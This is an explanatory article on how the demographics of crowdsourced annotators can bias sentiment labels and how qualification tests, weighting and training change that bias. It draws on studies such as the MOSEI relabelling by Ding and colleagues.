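# Annotator demographics and bias in crowdsourced sentiment labels, and what screening tests do about it

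## How crowdsourced sentiment labels are made

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge how positive or negative a text is, or sometimes a recording or video clip. Companies use it on product reviews, and researchers use it on political tweets. Most such software learns from examples that people have already judged. These people are called annotators, and their judgments, which may be categories like "negative" or points on a scale, are called sentiment labels. A large dataset can need hundreds of thousands of labels, so researchers often hire annotators, known as crowdworkers, through online platforms that offer short tasks for small payments.

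### One sentence, from review to test set

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In one of the treebank's sentences, a reviewer concedes that a film has "slow and repetitive parts" but finds in it "just enough spice to keep it interesting".

To build the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Socher and colleagues started with 10,662 snippets that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had collected from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Half were labeled positive and half negative, based on the verdict of the whole review. Socher and colleagues cleaned the text, split snippets that contained more than one sentence, and used a parser to break the resulting 11,855 sentences into 215,154 phrases. They then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the phrases.

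Mechanical Turk was a marketplace where employers, known as requesters, posted small tasks for approved workers. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it for full-time work, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it opened in late 2005, signed up more than 500,000 workers and typically underpaid them. Amazon set its permanent closure for 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Other platforms, such as Prolific, work in much the same way.

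Each crowdworker saw a phrase above a slider with 25 positions, which ran from "very negative" to "very positive" and started at neutral. The phrases appeared in random order so that the rest of the review could not influence the rating. Three annotators rated each phrase. The people who labelled a dataset are called its annotator pool.

Dataset makers then aggregate the annotators' labels for each text into one, by majority vote or averaging. Voting is the usual choice. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets whose makers reported using a statistical model instead. If two annotators call a sentence positive and one calls it negative, a majority vote records "positive", and the disagreement is lost unless the makers also release each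 annotator's labels. Some datasets have only one label per text, so there is nothing to aggregate. Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*, released 10,000 sentences about organic food, each labeled by one of ten annotators, so any bias an annotator had went directly into the data.

Finally, Socher and colleagues merged the slider positions into five classes and split the sentences into 8,544 to train a model, 1,101 to tune it and 2,210 to test it. The sentence about the spice was in the test set. Their best model, trained on the crowd's labels, got 85.4 per cent of the clearly positive or negative test sentences right, meaning that its output matched the crowd's labels for those sentences.

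### What the annotator is asked to judge

Annotators given only a slider from "very negative" to "very positive" could rate how the reviewer felt about the film, how favourable the wording is, or how the sentence strikes them as readers. Mohammad (2016) warns in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* that bare positive-negative-neutral instructions leave people unsure about many kinds of sentence and produce inconsistent labels. How an annotator's background affects the label also depends on what they are rating.

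What a writer felt is, at least in principle, a matter of fact, because one can ask the writer. Sharing the writer's background helps a reader guess those feelings because the two have experiences in common. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who labeled the emotions in their own posts. Six outsiders then tried to identify those emotions: three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. They were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the writer's emotions that a reader caught with the share of the reader's picks that were correct. Readers who shared the writer's background averaged 0.32, and the others averaged 0.28. The gap is statistically significant but small compared with how far both groups fell short of a perfect score.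 The task also used 27 emotions plus "neutral", so the gap may differ in size on a simple positive-negative scale.

Asking what the text expresses should produce the labels that depend least on who is reading. Mohammad suggests the wording "What kind of language is the speaker using?" and gives the example of the tweet "Evolution makes no sense", whose language is negative whether or not the annotator believes in evolution. Annotators still need to be familiar with the kind of language they are labeling. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes an experiment on hedged phrases in medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia". Annotators with medical training took these phrases to express a higher likelihood than lay annotators did, and their reading is probably closer to what the writers meant, since doctors write these records for other doctors. An annotator who is unfamiliar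 with a dialect or a style of understatement is in the same position as the lay annotators.

Labels for the reader's own reaction are different again, because a correct label depends partly on the reader's background. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) uses the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" as an example. The journalist may have felt nothing, but Italian and French readers will have strong and opposite reactions, and neither group is mistaken. A set of reaction labels can therefore be skewed only relative to a target population, the people whose reactions the labels are meant to represent. For a French sports site, that population might be French football fans, whom a pool of Italian annotators would represent poorly.

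Requesters can write instructions that reduce the influence of personal reactions. Buechel and Hahn asked annotators what an average reader would feel, not what they felt themselves, and Mohammad tells annotators to pick the answer most people would agree with. Wording can have a large effect on agreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. Annotators asked for their personal view on whether a tweet was hateful agreed 74 per cent of the time, while those who had to apply detailed written criteria agreed 94 per cent of the time. A short definition without the detailed criteria did not raise agreement (72.5 per cent). The effect would probably be smaller for sentiment, because opinions differ more over hate speech than over film reviews. An annotator told to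 answer for "most people" must still guess what most people think, presumably from the people she knows.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose a film dataset's labels are meant to represent cinema-goers in general, who would on average rate the sentence about the spice 3.4 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The annotator pool consists mostly of people who take faint praise generously, and its average rating is 3.9. Three annotators from this pool might answer 3, 4 and 5, and another three might answer 4, 4 and 4. This scatter is random error, which cancels out as more annotators are averaged. With three hundred annotators, the average would settle close to 3.9, still about half a point above 3.4. That gap is systematic bias, which remains however many annotators from the same pool are averaged. If the younger annotators averaged 4.0 and the older ones 3.3 on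 the same sentence, the 0.7 gap would be a group difference, which causes bias when the pool's mix of ages differs from the target population's.

Combining several readers' labels removed only part of the error in two studies. In *The Rating Game* (Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy, 2015), crowdworkers read film reviews and guessed the score out of ten that each reviewer had given. A single crowdworker missed by 1.15 points on average, while the mean of five crowdworkers missed by 0.96, as did the mean of three trained annotators. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) reports almost no gain from a majority vote on 1,440 social media posts, each labelled by three readers. A single reader matched the author's own emotion label with an F1 of 0.47 and the majority of three with 0.48, while readers matched one another at 0.57. Readers evidently share interpretations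 that the author does not. Demographics may not be the cause, since a post may leave out what a stranger would need to know, but recruiting more readers of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Dataset makers rarely have the author's answer, let alone a survey of the target population. They usually report how well the annotators agree, and a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

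$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had dealt out the same labels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. On a numerical scale the calculation can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that 1 against 5 counts for far more than 4 against 5.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score sharply. In Krippendorff's example, two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels fall in the same category, so chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement, and alpha is only 0.095. Researchers in the field conventionally treat values above 0.8 as reliable, according to Artstein.

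Labels can have a high alpha and still be biased, as an invented example shows. Two annotators from the same pool label ten sentences, and the bottom row gives the label that most of the target population would choose for each.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Annotator B | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
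| Target population | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − |

The annotators disagree on one sentence in ten, so $D_o$ is 0.1. Of their 20 labels, 9 are positive and 11 are negative, so $D_e$ is about 0.52 and alpha is about 0.81, which is reliable by the usual convention. Yet both annotators read sentences 6 and 7 as negative where the target population reads them as positive, and a third annotator with the same habits would do the same. Artstein notes that reliability is necessary for correct labels but not sufficient. A pool of similar people will also tend to have a higher alpha than a mixed one, even when the mixed pool's average is closer to the target population.

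### The usual safeguards

Requesters have four common ways of protecting themselves against bad work. A platform filter is an entry requirement that looks at a worker's record, such as the share of past tasks that requesters approved or the number of tasks finished. (Many requesters also restrict the country. Buechel and Hahn admitted workers from six English-speaking countries only, a rule that changes who is in the pool more than how carefully they work.)

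Workers must pass a qualification test before getting the real task. It usually consists of gold items, whose answers the requester has fixed in advance, such as "the worst film of the year" with the answer "negative". Borgholt and colleagues opened with eight gold items, scattered more through the task, and removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 70 per cent. They counted a rating as correct if it came within two points of the reviewer's own. This rule may have pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, because a crowdworker who thinks a review deserves something between 6 and 10 is safest answering 8. The crowd's ratings did cluster towards the middle, while the reviewers' were more extreme. Trained annotators, who faced no such test, clustered somewhat less than the crowd but still more than the reviewers, so the incentive can be only part of the explanation.

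Attention checks are questions inside the task that show whether the worker is reading. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a typical arrangement in an offensiveness dataset. Each batch of 40 questions contained one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated questions and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers discarded every batch with two or more failures, which removed 12 per cent of the data. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), workers can easily tell a plain attention check from a real question, so they can pass it and still do the real task badly.

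Careless work can also produce systematic error. Buechel and Hahn found that about 10 per cent of their ratings put a sentence at the very bottom of all three scales (pleasantness, excitement and feeling of control), a combination so improbable that they suspected fraud. They deleted these ratings, which would have lowered the averages. Screening can plausibly catch this kind of bias because it comes from people who are not reading the sentences.

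The last safeguard is better pay, which is meant to make annotators more careful and attract a wider range of people. Rates vary widely. Li and colleagues paid their outside annotators $2.00 for eight to ten minutes, or $12 to $15 an hour. Buechel and Hahn spent $1,578 on all of EmoBank, or about 1.5 cents for each rating of a sentence.

### What biased labels do to a model

The same pool of annotators normally labels both the training set and the test set, so a model that learns the pool's bias scores better on the test. Borgholt and colleagues trained a simple model on crowdworkers' ratings of film reviews. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.31 points from other crowd ratings and 1.60 points from the reviewers' own ratings. Part of that difference arises because reviewers use the ends of the scale more, which makes their ratings harder to predict by any method (always guessing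 the average misses by 2.15 points for reviewers and 1.85 for the crowd). But someone who wanted to know what reviewers thought, and saw only the 1.31 figure, would overestimate the model's accuracy.

The same thing can happen between groups of users. Suppose a model matches the pool's labels on 90 of 100 test sentences, and a group of users would read 15 of those 90 the opposite way but agree with the pool on the rest. The model's published accuracy is 90 per cent, but it is right for these users on only 75 of the 100 sentences.

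## What screening can remove in principle

Whether a test can reduce a pool's bias depends on where the bias comes from, and this is easier to see with a rating split into parts. For a single item, annotator $i$'s rating is

$$y_i = M + s_g + t_i + e_i$$

Here $M$ is the target population's average rating, which the requester wants to know. The group shift $s_g$ is the distance between $M$ and the average rating in the annotator's group $g$. The personal shift $t_i$ is how far this annotator tends to be from the rest of her group. The term $e_i$ is random error, such as a slip of the mouse, and would differ if she rated the item again.

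An annotator belongs to several groups at once, so Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, add a separate shift for each of gender, age, education and language. One grouping is enough to show what a test does. A more important refinement is the distinction Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw, in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, between annotators who read an item differently and annotators who keep missing something in it. In their example, two people both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. A requester who sees only the labels cannot tell her from someone who notices the sarcasm and finds it harmless, although only she has made a mistake.

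### The bias of a skewed pool

Let $m_g = M + s_g$ be the average rating that group $g$ gives the item, $q_g$ the group's share of the target population and $p_g$ its share of the annotator pool. The target population's average is the sum of $q_g m_g$ over the groups, and the pool's average is the sum of $p_g m_g$. The bias is the difference:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g (p_g - q_g)\, m_g$$

Personal shifts and random errors do not contribute to the bias because each averages zero within a group. The bias is also zero if every group gives the item the same average rating, no matter how unbalanced the pool's mix of groups is.

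Suppose the scale runs from −1 to +1 and the target population is half group A and half group B. Group A rates an item +0.2 on average and group B rates it −0.2, so the right answer is 0. If the pool is 80 per cent A, its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.12, and adding more people from the same pool will not move it. The group averages of ±0.2 are assumed here and cannot be derived from the algebra.

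The figure is invented, and finding out how much real groups differ requires measurement. If they differed by a tenth as much, the bias would be 0.012.

For the average of $n$ ratings from annotators drawn independently from the pool, the expected squared error is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

where $v$ is the variance of single ratings. If $v$ is 0.36, so that a typical rating lies about 0.6 from the pool's average, the two terms are equal at 25 annotators. From there on, most of the error is bias. Even an unlimited number of ratings from this pool would be no more accurate than 25 ratings from people drawn at random from the target population, assuming their ratings have the same spread.

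Survey researchers have seen this happen on a large scale. In spring 2021 a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on vaccination against COVID-19. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared it with official counts and found that by May it was 17 percentage points too high. In April its estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have given. They break the error of any sample average into three factors:

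$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the size of the population, $\sigma$ is the spread of its answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person ends up in the sample. With 250,000 respondents out of about 250 million adults, a correlation of 0.01 can put a yes-or-no estimate off by about 16 percentage points. A qualification test also affects who ends up in the sample, so it can raise or lower this correlation.

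### How a test changes the bias

Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B pass a test. Because the pool was 80 per cent A, about 86 per cent of those who pass are from A (72 for every 12 from B), and the bias rises from +0.12 to about +0.14. If both groups pass at the same rate, the bias stays at +0.12, however strict the test is. If the pass rates are reversed, it falls to about +0.09.

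Fairly small differences in how annotators read sentences can produce pass rates this far apart. Suppose a test has eight gold items and a pass mark of 70 per cent, so that passing takes six correct answers. An annotator who agrees with the answer key on 90 per cent of such items passes 96 per cent of the time. One who agrees on 75 per cent passes only 68 per cent of the time, even if she reads every sentence with equal care. Requesters who have no gold items sometimes score annotators by how well they agree with one another, which in effect makes the majority's answers the key. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) shows how this can lead a requester to mistake competent annotators from a minority for poor ones.

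Pass rates are one of three routes by which screening can change the bias. Let $p'_g$ be group $g$'s share of the pool after the test, $a_g$ the average rating that its passing members would have given before any training, and $c_g$ the average they give afterwards. The change in bias is then exactly

$$\underbrace{\sum_g (p'_g - p_g)\, m_g}_{\text{unequal pass rates}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p'_g\,(a_g - m_g)}_{\text{selection within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p'_g\,(c_g - a_g)}_{\text{training}}$$

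Selection within groups matters when the people who pass are not typical of their group. In group B, those whose readings are closest to group A's may be the most likely to match the key. If the group B members who pass rate the item −0.1 on average, the bias rises to about +0.16. Training matters because many tests show people the right answers, and people learn from them. The table shows the same item after each change. In the last two rows, training moves everyone halfway towards the answer in the key.

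| Pool | A's average | B's average | Share of A | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | +0.20 | −0.20 | 80% | +0.12 |
| With unequal pass rates | +0.20 | −0.20 | 86% | +0.14 |
| And selection within group B | +0.20 | −0.10 | 86% | +0.16 |
| And training towards a key of +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 86% | +0.18 |
| Or training towards a key of 0 | +0.10 | −0.05 | 86% | +0.08 |

Training towards group A's answer shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.30 to 0.15, so the annotators agree more, but their average moves further from the target. Training towards 0, the target population's average, halves the bias, but the requester would need to know that average to write the answer key. A requester could find it for a few gold items by surveying the target population.

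A test can also be useful when it increases bias. Suppose it raises the bias from 0.12 to 0.14 but keeps out erratic annotators, which cuts the variance of single ratings from 0.36 to 0.25. With three annotators per item, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) falls from 0.37 to 0.32. With 300, it rises from 0.12 to 0.15. The test reduces the error when there are fewer than about 18 annotators per item. Most datasets have only a few, so their individual labels would improve. But a model learns from thousands of items, so random errors largely cancel out while a shift in the same direction across the whole dataset remains.

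A requester who knows each annotator's group can weight the ratings instead. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, weight each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the pool that is 80 per cent A, a rating from A would count 0.625 times and one from B 2.5 times, which brings the bias to zero. They tested this on simulated labels for offensive tweets. Half of the simulated population was more likely to call a tweet offensive, and the skewed pools had two or three times as many annotators from the other half. Models trained on the skewed labels gave poorer estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and repeating the under-represented group's labels largely corrected this. The models' yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a modest shift flips the majority only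 on tweets where opinion is nearly even. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction did not help across the full set of tweets. Eckman and colleagues set the group differences themselves, so the simulation is not evidence of how large real differences are.

Weighting cannot undo selection within a group. If only the milder members of group B pass, giving A and B equal weight still leaves a bias of +0.05. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes this problem in surveys of volunteering. People who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, even within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments leave the estimates too high.

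### Biases that a test does remove

Some annotators shift the average without representing anyone in the target population. Suppose a tenth of the pool always clicks the most positive option, and A still makes up 80 per cent of the rest. Nobody in the target population reads texts that way, so this group's $q_g$ is zero and everything it adds to the average is error. The bias on the example item is now +0.21. A test that catches all of these clickers, and passes 90 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B, lowers it to +0.14. The unequal pass rates add some bias, but removing the clickers takes away more. On this item, the test reduces the bias overall if clickers make up more than about 3 per cent of the pool.

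Opinion polls have clickers of this kind too. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Pew Research Center (2020) flagged people who approved of whatever they were asked about, took the survey repeatedly, gave several nonsensical answers or said they lived outside the United States. They made up 7 per cent of a crowdsourced sample. Across the study, 78 per cent of such respondents approved of President Trump and 84 per cent approved of Obamacare, a combination that is rare among the public. Dropping them lowered Trump's approval in the crowdsourced sample from 35 to 31 per cent. Results barely changed for questions without a positive option, such as which party people trusted more on the economy. Sentiment scales always have a positive end, so they seem vulnerable to the same bias, although the suspect ratings Buechel and Hahn deleted were all at the bottom of the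 scale.

Pew's results give two reasons not to rely on screening alone. First, people who failed an ordinary attention check, skipped questions or answered too fast held much the same views as everyone else, so removing them would have corrected little. Second, removing the bogus respondents moved the crowdsourced estimate of Trump's approval further from most national polls at the time, which put it closer to 40 per cent than 30. This happened because the sample was also younger and more liberal than the country, and the false approvals had partly offset that skew.

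Fixed answers also reveal some careless annotators. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset on harmful language in which 19 of 123 annotators had failed the dataset creators' quality checks. Most of the 19 labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out varied their answers unusually little. Filters based on agreement can miss such people, because someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with the others fairly often. A gold test can also miss them if most of its answers are the same. If six of eight are "positive", someone who always clicks "positive" can pass, so the test needs a balance of correct answers.

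Random clicking pulls average ratings towards the middle of the scale, even though it favours neither side. If attentive readers rate a sentence +0.8 and a tenth of the pool clicks at random, the average drops to +0.72, and adding annotators from the same pool does not correct this. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) shows the same effect in a survey method where people say whether exactly one of two statements is true. Random answers move the estimate towards one half, and the distortion is greatest for rare behaviour. Screening out random clickers therefore removes some systematic bias as well as noise.

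A language test can also remove bias caused by misunderstood language, if the labels are meant to represent fluent readers. A reader who does not know the idiom may take "can't complain" as a complaint, and everyone with the same gap in their English will err in the same direction. But it is hard to know which differences are misunderstandings. In Liu and colleagues' data, native speakers of English labelled 16.9 per cent of a set of Wikipedia comments toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8 per cent. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the non-native speakers missed insults or minded them less.

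### When an answer can be wrong

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, the requester asks annotators for their own views, and the resulting dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, the requester asks them all to apply a single view set out in guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

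In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on 200 tweets, the descriptive group was asked for a personal view ("Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"), and the prescriptive group was given detailed criteria and told to disregard their feelings. Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha corrects agreement for chance, was 0.20 for the descriptive group and 0.78 for the prescriptive group. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary tweets, because the researchers chose only tweets that had split earlier annotators two to one, and put ten men and ten women in each group, expecting them to disagree.

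*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also found, in a study of toxic language, that annotators agreed more when they were given criteria. Agreement was lowest between labels made with criteria and labels made without them. Like training, criteria apparently change what people are judging as well as making them more consistent.

A test with right answers suits prescriptive annotation, where $M$ is the label the guidelines require. Any departure from that label is an error, whichever group makes it, so a test that turns away people who make such errors reduces bias. In descriptive annotation, $M$ is the average of what people in the target population think. If a requester sets a right answer to "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", the test will turn people away for their opinions, and the remaining labels will no longer describe the population.

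Sentiment tasks often do not make clear which kind they are. A bare slider from "very negative" to "very positive" comes with no guidelines for settling a disputed sentence, yet the requester may still test workers against an answer key. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They recommend filtering out annotators who ignore the instructions or do not belong to the intended population. When the instructions are vague or the answer depends on personal values, they recommend rewriting the instructions, because replacing the annotators would not fix the cause.

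Descriptive tasks can still use screening tests, as long as honest differences of opinion do not affect who passes. A requester can check language and attention, or use gold items so clear that nearly everyone in the target population agrees on them. Röttger and colleagues note that even very subjective tasks have such items. Passing them shows that a worker is reading, but gives little indication of how she will label faint praise.

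Requesters can also give people the same items twice and look for those who contradict themselves, which requires no answer key. Researchers seldom do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported it. Chew and colleagues analysed a related check, in which four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and then reviewed the labels and explanations two months later, without knowing whose they were. Some annotators rejected their own earlier work far more often than others did, while the choice of sentence pair made almost no difference. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that a requester can find unreliable annotators without penalising unusual views. Repeating items cannot catch a worker who always clicks "positive", because she never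 contradicts herself.

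## Do different groups label sentiment differently?

The worked examples so far assumed that one group rates an item at +0.2 and another at −0.2. Measuring how far apart real groups are requires a dataset that records who gave each label, and few do. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues asked the researchers behind 23 papers for this information. Sixteen replied, and most had never collected it. Two sentiment datasets record their annotators' backgrounds, one of video clips and one of tweets and blog posts about age.

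### Ratings of video clips by age and gender

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, relabelled 500 clips from MOSEI, a large collection of YouTube clips, each about seven seconds long, in which one person talks to the camera, often reviewing a film. Three crowdworkers had rated each clip for the original dataset, which does not include their demographics. Ding and colleagues presented each clip in four forms (complete, sound only, silent, and as text), which made 2,000 items. They collected about fifteen ratings per item on Prolific, which gives requesters its workers' age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each annotator rated 30 items from −3 (highly negative) to +3 (highly positive). The instructions were to rate the speaker's attitude, not the annotator's own opinion.

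Ding and colleagues had some difficulty recruiting a varied pool of annotators. They opened the first 500 places to anyone in the United States who spoke fluent English and had an approval rate above 97 per cent. Women supplied 79 per cent of the resulting labels, and people aged 30 or under supplied 85 per cent. For the next 500 places, Ding and colleagues ran separate rounds that admitted only people over 30, only people who were not female, or only people who were not white. These rounds filled slowly and only partly corrected the imbalance. Women's share fell to 73 per cent, white annotators' share fell from 73 to 67 per cent, and the over-40s' share rose from 6 to 17 per cent. Each round controlled only one characteristic, so a round for people over 30 could still fill up with women. Ding and colleagues avoided combined filters, such as "neither female nor white", because some of those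 groups were very small on the platform.

The researchers kept 886 of the 1,034 participants, dropping those who left items unanswered, finished too quickly or had connection problems. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for each annotator's habits and each clip's content, so that thirty ratings from one generous person do not count as thirty separate pieces of evidence.

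Ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of age (standard error 0.0013). A 40-year age difference therefore corresponds to 0.18 points, or 3 per cent of the scale's range, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.28 points. This estimate is approximate because the relation with age was not linear. Women's ratings differed from other annotators' by 0.066 points (standard error 0.032).

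Ethnicity had no significant effect on its own, but the gender gap varied between ethnic groups (p = 0.026, so chance alone would produce variation this large about once in 40 tries). The paper's introduction lists ethnicity and education among the factors that significantly affect ratings, but its results section gives no separate effect for either. None of the demographic differences changed significantly between text, sound and video, so the age effect presumably holds for written text too.

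The bias formula converts these figures into an error for a whole pool. Annotators in the first batch were 25.5 years old on average. If the target population averaged 45, this pool would rate clips about 0.09 points too low. Recruiting older people raised the average age to 29.5, which cuts the shortfall to 0.07. A pool that is 73 per cent women would be off by 0.015 points if the population is half women. For comparison, a clip's new average typically lay about 0.65 points from its original label. A shift of 0.09 will rarely change whether a single clip counts as positive, but it could mislead someone comparing the average mood of two large collections labelled by different pools.

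### What a different pool does to a model's score

Ding and colleagues also asked how much a model's accuracy depends on who labels the test set. They tested three sentiment models, MulT and the newer MAG-BERT and MAG-XLNet, all trained on the original MOSEI labels. They sorted their own annotators into sixteen groups by age band and gender, and made new labels for the 500 clips by taking a weighted average of the groups' ratings. They searched by computer for the weights that brought these labels closest to the original ones, and then for those that took them furthest away, while keeping every group's weight at 1 per cent or more. A third set of weights followed the US census.

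The table shows what percentage of the time each model matched the labels on whether a clip was positive or negative. The last column gives the same percentage for the original human labels.

| Labels used as the test | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MOSEI labels | 79.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 100 |
| New labels, most similar weights | 77.8 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
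| New labels, US population weights | 77.0 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| New labels, least similar weights | 72.9 | 71.5 | 72.9 | 78.5 |

The paper's headline figure is MulT's drop from 77.8 to 72.9 per cent, a gap of 4.9 points. This is a worst case, because the search selected the least similar weights for their disagreement with the original labels, and nobody would recruit the pool they describe. Chance probably also contributed to the disagreement, since groups with few annotators have noisy averages, and noise can easily move labels far from any fixed target.

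The US population weights are a better guide to what a more representative pool would do. With them, MulT scored 0.8 points lower, MAG-XLNet scored 1.2 points lower, and MAG-BERT scored the same. A drop of 0.8 points is about four clips out of 500. Even this small drop is doubtful, because the "most similar" weights were apparently not the closest available. The search for them was supposed to minimise the average distance from the original labels, but that distance was 0.661 points with the selected weights and 0.644 with the US population weights.

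The first two rows show a larger change. MAG-XLNet falls from 86.1 to 76.6 per cent when the new annotators' labels replace the old ones, and it loses its lead over MulT. Ding and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned patterns in the original labels that reflect the annotators' demographics. But the search could change the mix of ages and genders and still recovered little of the loss, so most of the loss probably has another cause. Training is one possibility, because the original annotators had watched instructional videos that Ding and colleagues could not obtain.

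Scores against the labels of single groups show a similar pattern. All three models matched the labels of annotators aged 30 or over slightly better than those of younger ones (77.2 against 75.6 per cent for MulT). Their scores for white and non-white annotators differed by no more than half a point. Gender made more difference, at least for MulT, which matched women's labels on 76.8 per cent of clips and other annotators' on 73.2 per cent.

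### Whose readings the original labels match

Women's average ratings correlated 0.76 with the original MOSEI labels, while other annotators' averages correlated only 0.60. Ding and colleagues infer that the original labels lean towards women's opinions. But the comparison is uneven because women gave 73 per cent of the ratings, so each clip had roughly ten ratings from women and four from everyone else. An average of four ratings has more random error than an average of ten, so it would correlate less with the original labels even if both groups judged every clip the same way.

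The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates how much less. If a single rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Krippendorff's alpha among the women was 0.47, which can be used as an estimate of $\rho$. The average of ten ratings then has a reliability of 0.90, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.78. Correlation with an outside standard is proportional to the square root of reliability, so the average ratings of four women should correlate with the original labels at about 0.76 × √(0.78/0.90) = 0.71. This drop from 0.76 to 0.71 accounts for a third of the gap.

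The true share is probably higher. Annotators received their items at random, so some clips would have had only one or two ratings from people who were not women, which makes the averages for those clips even noisier. The expected correlation falls to about 0.68 after allowing for this and using the more exact averages of 9.7 and 3.6 ratings per clip. The smaller number of raters would then account for about half of the gap. By the same calculation, it explains most of the smaller gap between white and other annotators, 0.74 against 0.67.

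Some of the gender gap seems real. In a separate simulation, Ding and colleagues varied the proportion of women but drew exactly three ratings per clip, which removes the problem of unequal numbers. Similarity to the original labels still rose slightly with the share of women. This could be because the original annotators were mostly women, but that is a guess, since the dataset does not say who they were.

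Comparing age groups is fairer, because people aged 31 to 40 and people over 40 gave almost the same number of ratings (16 and 17 per cent of the total) and agreed among themselves about equally well. Yet the average ratings of the 31-to-40s correlated 0.68 with the original labels, and those of the over-40s only 0.59. Noise is unlikely to explain this difference, so the over-40s apparently interpreted some clips differently.

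### Tweets and blog posts about age

Sentiment software scores sentences more positively when they contain the word "young" instead of "old". Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and copied each one with "young" in its place. They ran both versions through 15 sentiment programs. A sentence about an old man standing near the tide line, for example, scored lower than the same sentence about a young man. Overall, the "young" version was 66 per cent more likely to score as positive.

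To trace the source, they trained a simple classifier on a large set of tweets. On average, it gave the "young" sentences a 0.067 higher probability of being positive than the "old" ones. When they removed every tweet that mentioned "old" or "young" from the training set, the difference fell to 0.006.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) cites that study as evidence that annotators' backgrounds influence how they label sentiment, but the study does not show this. An automatic process, rather than annotators, labelled each tweet as positive or negative from its emoticons. The bias therefore came from how people write about age on Twitter, and the experiment never compared older and younger annotators.

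The same research led to a dataset that could settle the question. It contains 14,071 texts, mostly tweets with the words "old" or "young" and passages from blogs about ageing. Its 1,481 annotators stated their age, gender and race, and about four of them labelled each text on a five-point scale.

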